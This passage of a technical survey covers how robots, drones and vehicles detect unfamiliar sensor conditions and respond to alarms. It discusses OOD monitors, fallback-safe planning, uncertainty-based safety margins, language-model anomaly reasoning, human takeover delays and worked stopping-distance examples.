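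or 4.1%, more than twice as much. Frosted blur had this effect on the OOD monitor in the runway tests.

The Rogan–Gladen correction also fails when the detector and the network fail on the same images. Suppose the shifted images, which make up 10% of the total, now show a haze. The detector catches only 20% of them, and the network is right on only 30%. True accuracy falls to 88.5%, and the alarm rate falls to 11%. Because the correction still uses the old catch rate, it estimates that only 1.4% of images are shifted and that accuracy has risen to 94.5%.

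As a partial remedy, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues offer a second version of their model that records accuracy separately for images with and without an alarm in each condition. This version captures shared failures that appear in the calibration images, but not those that occur only in conditions the images don't cover. SafeDrones assumes a perfect monitoring system, an assumption that Aslansefat and colleagues list as something to improve.

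### What guidance and standards ask for

European aviation guidance is the most explicit about monitoring inputs. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, EASA asks developers to monitor whether a component's inputs stay within its operational design domain, in both range and distribution, to monitor its outputs, and to indicate deviations. Checking the distribution takes more than range checks on altitude or time of day; it requires something like an OOD monitor. EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. By September 2026 it was moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

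Many drone operators use a procedure called SORA to assess a planned flight, including the risk to people below. *A Bayesian Network Augmentation of JARUS SORA 2.5* (2026) keeps the procedure's fixed decision rules and adds probabilities only where conditions are uncertain. This extension is a proof of concept and not part of the official method.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards from limited perception, and ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI, including measures during operation. Neither sets a minimum share of errors that a monitor must catch. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires strategies to detect conditions that shorten the sensors' range and to compensate for them, for example by slowing down. A car could meet this requirement with a visibility check and no general OOD detector.

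ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, assigns performance levels to safety functions such as stopping. Level d, a common one, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. This limit covers hardware failures in the control system, not how often a neural network may miss a person in smoke. Two German documents are closer to the methods in this section. Schneider and colleagues cite the application rule VDE-AR-E 2842 for supervisors that monitor a system's normal behaviour, and DIN SPEC 92005, on uncertainty in machine learning, refers to SafeML.

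Reich and colleagues point out that a monitor that protects against a hazard must meet the safety level required for that hazard. For their trucks this is ASIL D, the strictest level in the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262. Simple ConSert logic can meet such a level with ordinary engineering methods. Schneider and colleagues consider it an open question whether a learned risk model can do so. They would let learned models handle most situations but leave the final responsibility for safety to a simpler, conventional layer.

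## What can a robot safely do after an alarm?

Sinha and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a robot must always choose an action, even when an alarm signals that its camera shouldn't be trusted. Stopping is usually safe for a warehouse cart, dangerous for a car on a motorway and impossible for an aeroplane in flight.

| Response | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Room behind the robot | Fast traffic; aeroplanes, which need airspeed |
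| Widen safety margins | An obstacle that the robot still detects | Missed obstacles; narrow passages |
| Use another sensor | A sensor that the same conditions leave working | A van or thick fog that blocks both sensors |
| Hand over to a person | Someone who is ready and can see enough | Hazards a few seconds away |
| Retreat | A clear way back | People or vehicles that have moved in behind |
| Stop | A place where standing still is safe | Motorways, railway crossings, drifting boats |

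A robot can combine these responses, as the Zoox robotaxi did when it braked in smoke, stopped, and backed away under remote guidance. Slowing down helps with most of the other responses, because stopping distance shrinks with the square of speed. Widening margins is more limited, because the robot can't put a margin around a pedestrian that the network has missed completely.

A robot can choose among these responses using rules written in advance, such as ConSerts, but only if the chosen response is still possible when the alarm comes.

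### Keeping an escape route open

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a method that plans the escape before any alarm, so that a drone that loses its camera does not have to land on a busy road. The method uses model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first command and plans again.

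Their method relies on a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe without the suspect perception. A drone that has landed in an empty field with its motors off is in such a state. Formally, a set R is a recovery set if

f(x, π(g(x)), w) ∈ R for every x in R and every disturbance w

Here x is the robot's state, g(x) is the measurement that still works, π is a rule that turns this measurement into a command, and f gives the next state. In words, no expected gust of wind can push the robot out of the set.

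The controller then works as follows:

1. Engineers choose how large a perception error the robot must tolerate in normal use.
2. At each time step, the controller plans a normal route and a fallback route. The fallback must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, for every tolerable error and every expected disturbance, using only the measurements that still work.
3. Both routes must begin with the same command, so the robot can carry it out without giving up either route.
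4. If there is no alarm, the controller plans both routes again.
5. If there is an alarm, the robot follows the rest of the last fallback route. The controller calculated that route before the alarm, from an estimate it still had reason to trust.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground representing a busy road. With one controller, the drone kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only after finding a route to a landing place on the far side. With another, which looked for a landing place only after the camera failed, the drone came down on the road. The drone had a perfect monitor in this test, so the result reflects only the planning.

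Hodge and colleagues describe a related design that calculates which states the robot could reach in the next few moments and passes control to a separate safety controller if any of them is unsafe. This design does not plan a second route.

### Limiting the missed failures

A real monitor also needs a threshold. The conformal method described earlier sets one from familiar data and limits false alarms. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone set theirs from recorded failures, which lets them limit missed failures instead. In each calibration run, they noted the monitor's score when the perception error first exceeded the tolerance. Using one score per run avoids treating nearly identical video frames as independent evidence.

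With n recorded failures and a tolerance δ, the monitor raises an alarm when

(number of recorded scores above the new score + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 1 − δ

leaving aside ties. With 49 failures and δ = 0.1, the new score must exceed at least five of the recorded ones. If perception fails during a run, the chance that the monitor gives no alarm by the first moment of failure is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + D

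where D measures how far conditions in use differ from those in calibration, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. In the example, the limit is 12% if D is zero.

A very low limit on a monitor's miss rate requires many recorded failures. A 5% limit requires at least 20, and a limit of one in 10,000 requires 10,000. With fewer, the monitor can meet the limit only by raising an alarm all the time.

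The main test used a flight simulator in which an aircraft taxied along a runway. A network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. Its 40,000 training images all showed clear mornings, but the test runs included rain, snow and night. The fallback was to brake to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone carried out 900 test runs:

- The miss rate stayed within the limit at every tolerance they tried.
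- False alarms were close to zero even with a limit of 5%.
- With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway.
- More than 80% of the runs in which the aircraft stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

The perception network had not been trained on the weather in the test runs, but the monitor had been calibrated on it. The calibration and test runs came from the same mixture of conditions, so D was zero by design. If the robot met a kind of smoke that no calibration run contained, D could be large, and nobody could calculate it.

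The safety argument also assumes that some measurements stay accurate after the alarm. The aircraft needed only its speed, which the simulator always reported correctly, and the drone needed its orientation and velocity. A delivery robot could probably brake using its wheel sensors alone, but a drone that relies on its camera to hold position would lose its fallback along with its normal perception. The method has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm, so a single false alarm ends the trip.

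### Widening the margin as uncertainty grows

A robot can also respond gradually. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, adjust the safety margin to the network's estimated uncertainty. CBF stands for control barrier function, a number h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The robot may accept a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −κ(h)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. The closer the robot is to danger, the more slowly it may approach. Suppose h is the clearance to a wall in metres and κ(h) is 0.5h. The robot may then approach at 2 m/s from 4 m away, at 0.5 m/s from 1 m away, and not at all at zero clearance. A safety filter takes the command from the normal controller and makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition.

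This only works if the robot knows its clearance. To allow for perception errors, the filter uses a stricter condition:

dh/dt − ε(c₁ + c₂‖u‖) ≥ −κ(h)

Here ε is the assumed error, ‖u‖ is the size of the command, and c₁ and c₂ describe how strongly an error affects the calculation. If the subtracted term is 0.5 m/s in the wall example, the robot may approach at no more than 1.5 m/s from 4 m away. If the term is 2 m/s, the robot cannot approach at all.

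Earlier versions used a fixed rule for ε. Yun and Azizan calculate it from an uncertainty score U, for each quantity the network estimates:

assumed error = φ × U

The method sets φ to the largest ratio of actual error to the uncertainty score U on familiar calibration data, then combines the assumed errors into a single ε. U came from either SCOD, which adds such a score to an already trained network, or an ensemble of five networks.

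The filter was tested on a simulated small racing car with a lidar. The perception network had been trained on small round obstacles, and the tests used much larger squares, triangles and stars. Each row covers 1,000 runs.

| Safety filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for error | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Margin from SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Margin from the ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

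The ensemble was slightly better than SCOD at telling the new obstacles from the old ones, but it made the car much less useful. On familiar data, both methods give an assumed distance error of about 0.17 m. On the new shapes, the average SCOD score rose by a factor of about 2.5, which implies an error of roughly 0.4 m. The ensemble's scores often rose tenfold or more, which implies an error of nearly 2 m, and the car often didn't move. Being good at detecting unfamiliar inputs therefore doesn't show that a method's scores are the right size for setting a margin.

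In a second simulation, a four-legged robot walked towards a cube in washed-out light that imitated dense fog. It collided in 97 of 100 runs without the margin and in none with it. Because the robot had no destination, the test could not show whether it could still do useful work with the margin.

The mathematical guarantee holds only if the true error never exceeds the assumed error. In the racing-car tests with SCOD, the true distance was within the assumed range only 20.6% of the time, so the guarantee cannot explain why there were no collisions in 1,000 runs. The true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Yun and Azizan acknowledge that calibration on familiar data gives no formal guarantee on unfamiliar data.

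The choice of calibration data is also somewhat suspect. To keep φ from becoming too large, Yun and Azizan removed examples with unusual uncertainty scores, including those where the network was wrong but its uncertainty was very low. Those are the confident errors that a robot most needs to survive. Keeping them cut the share of successful runs from 96.1% to 28.3%. The tests also did not include a fixed margin for comparison, so they do not show how much of the benefit came from adjusting the margin.

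### A fast detector and a slow judge

Neither method can distinguish a harmless novelty, such as the turquoise bollard, from a dangerous one. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that pairs a fast detector with a slower language model to make that distinction.

An object detector describes the scene in words, and a small language model converts the description into an embedding. A fast anomaly detector compares this embedding with those from earlier, uneventful trips and raises an alarm if none is similar enough. A larger language model then reads the description and chooses whether to continue or use one of several prepared fallbacks, such as landing in a field.

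The answer may arrive too late to be useful, so AESOP extends fallback-safe control. If the answer can take up to K time steps, the controller plans a route to every available fallback, and all the routes must share their first K commands. The robot follows these shared commands while it waits, so every fallback stays within reach. In practice, the drone usually slows down.

In all 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the fallback area that the language model chose. The 2023 method, which does not account for the waiting time, succeeded in 23% of cases, and a controller that began planning only after the danger appeared succeeded in 15%. These figures measure whether the drone could reach the chosen area, not whether the choice was right. The simulation assumed that the model would answer within 1.5 seconds, but on the hardware tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4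 took 18.9.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was faster than GPT-4 but less accurate. In written scenarios for an air taxi, with both models reasoning step by step, GPT-4 chose a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 82% and 28%. On a real drone, the system correctly ignored an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground and diverted when another drone was already on the landing pad.

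Describing the scene in words makes the anomaly detector less sensitive to harmless visual changes. In simulated driving, a version that compared images directly raised false alarms in 5% of normal cases. The rate rose to 57% when its stored examples came only from routes that never passed an anomaly. But a written description can't include a pedestrian the object detector missed. In the main driving test, the word-based detectors worked from correct lists of objects, which a real robot would not have.

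Later systems reduce the waiting time. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes FORTRESS, which uses periods of normal operation to identify possible fallback goals and likely dangers. After an alarm, it only has to plan a route to one of those goals that avoids unsafe areas. Its developers tested it in simulation and on a real drone. For robot arms, *FrankenBot* (2025) uses fixed rules for predictable faults, a small language model when rearranging the current task is enough, and its slowest model, a large vision-language model, to make a new plan in the hardest cases.

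*Event-Adaptive Motion Planning with Distilled Vision-Language Model in Safety-Critical Situations* (Huang, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for unusual behaviour as well as unusual objects. In a driving simulation, a small vision-language model examines the last three frames up to three times a second, so it can react when something familiar, such as a pedestrian, suddenly moves into the road. A second model then chooses a strategy such as yielding, which changes the controller's speed and safety distance. The car keeps its previous settings until the answer arrives. This keeps the control stable, but unlike AESOP, the system does not reserve an escape route in the meantime.

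K has to cover the slowest answer, so average response times can be misleading. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reports that a mobile robot received answers in 6.0 seconds on average across 125 tests, but the slowest took 25.2 seconds. The answers were right 91.2% of the time.

Such delays are sometimes acceptable on boats. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) marked up to 15 short paths over open water on a camera image and asked vision-language models to pick one or hold position. Because software had already removed paths that came too close to the shore, even a poor answer should not run the boat aground. If no valid answer arrives, the boat holds position.

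The test used 40 harbour scenes with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. One model took 5.7 seconds and scored 0.83 out of 1 for understanding the scene, while the slowest took 59 seconds and scored 0.87. Choosing a path was harder, and the best system chose one that most human raters accepted in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for always holding position and 50% for always turning to starboard. With only 40 scenes, the best system's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 80%.

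Christensen and colleagues also ran the system five times on a real boat, where the model took about 30 seconds. A person triggered each alarm by hand, so these runs tested the response but not the detector.

### When a person takes over

A person can take over the controls or give remote assistance, usually by answering a question while the robot continues to drive itself. Either way, the robot has to stay safe until the person responds.

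Handing control to a human can be slow. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which takeover could take more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. On merchant ships, surveyed crews estimated that it could take minutes, partly because someone may have to walk to the controls. An attentive operator in the Tempe crash would have had only two to four seconds. In another study, remote supervisors did worse with three vessels than with one, and their results also depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration in realistic conditions that one person could reliably supervise several vessels.

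Road vehicles differ from ships, so the exact times may not carry over. In a fleet, the same fog can also set off many alarms at once. Suppose five operators supervise 100 delivery robots, and each case takes one operator two minutes. If fog stops 50 robots together, the last ones wait 18 minutes for help. The operators may see only the foggy images that caused the alarms. They can also make mistakes, as a remote assistant did in the Waymo school-bus case.

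Good controls can make the handover safer. On Christensen and colleagues' boat, moving the joystick immediately gave the operator at least half of the control, and this share then rose smoothly to full control. If the radio link failed partway through, the boat returned to automatic control. Operators asked for a permanent display of who was in control, short messages, and warnings on the camera view so that they did not have to keep looking at a separate map.

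A robot can sometimes hand control to a person before an emergency. *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (Paudel, 2022) describes a vehicle that records how well it detects pedestrians at each location. On later visits, it drives itself only where its record is good enough, given the potential harm of a mistake and the burden of asking for help. This gives the person more warning, but Paudel notes that relying on people may be impractical in many applications. Past records are also of little use when a hazard such as smoke appears at a location for the first time.

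### From the first image to a standstill

A delivery drone might be flying at 2.5 m/s, about the average speed in the AESOP simulation, when a strange object appears on its landing pad. On AESOP's hardware, the object detector and the small language model together take about 0.05 seconds, and the controller runs ten times a second. If we allow 0.1 seconds for detection, the drone travels 0.25 m in that time.

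Suppose the eventual decision is to stop and hover, and the drone can brake at 2 m/s². It could keep its full speed until the decision arrives, slow to 0.5 m/s as soon as the alarm sounds, or stop and hover at once. The table shows how far it travels in each case from the first image of the object to a standstill.

| Who decides | Decision time | Full speed while waiting | Slows to 0.5 m/s | Hovers at once |
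|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.1 s | 9.6 m | 2.9 m | 1.8 m |
| GPT-4 | 18.9 s | 49.0 m | 10.8 m | 1.8 m |
| A person | 20 s | 51.8 m | 11.3 m | 1.8 m |

If an object is 10 m away and a drone keeps flying at full speed while it waits for GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer, an average response time lets it stop less than half a metre from the object. An answer 0.2 seconds slower than average would come too late. If the drone slows down before the answer arrives, it stops about 7 m away with the same response time. If it hovers immediately, its distance from the object doesn't depend on how long the decision takes, but hovering uses battery power and requires a position estimate that doesn't rely on the suspect camera.

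Detection delay matters more once the drone itself responds to the alarm. If the monitor waits for six unusual frames, as in the earlier martingale example, detection takes 0.6 seconds instead of 0.1. The drone then travels 3.1 m before it hovers, about 70% farther than before.
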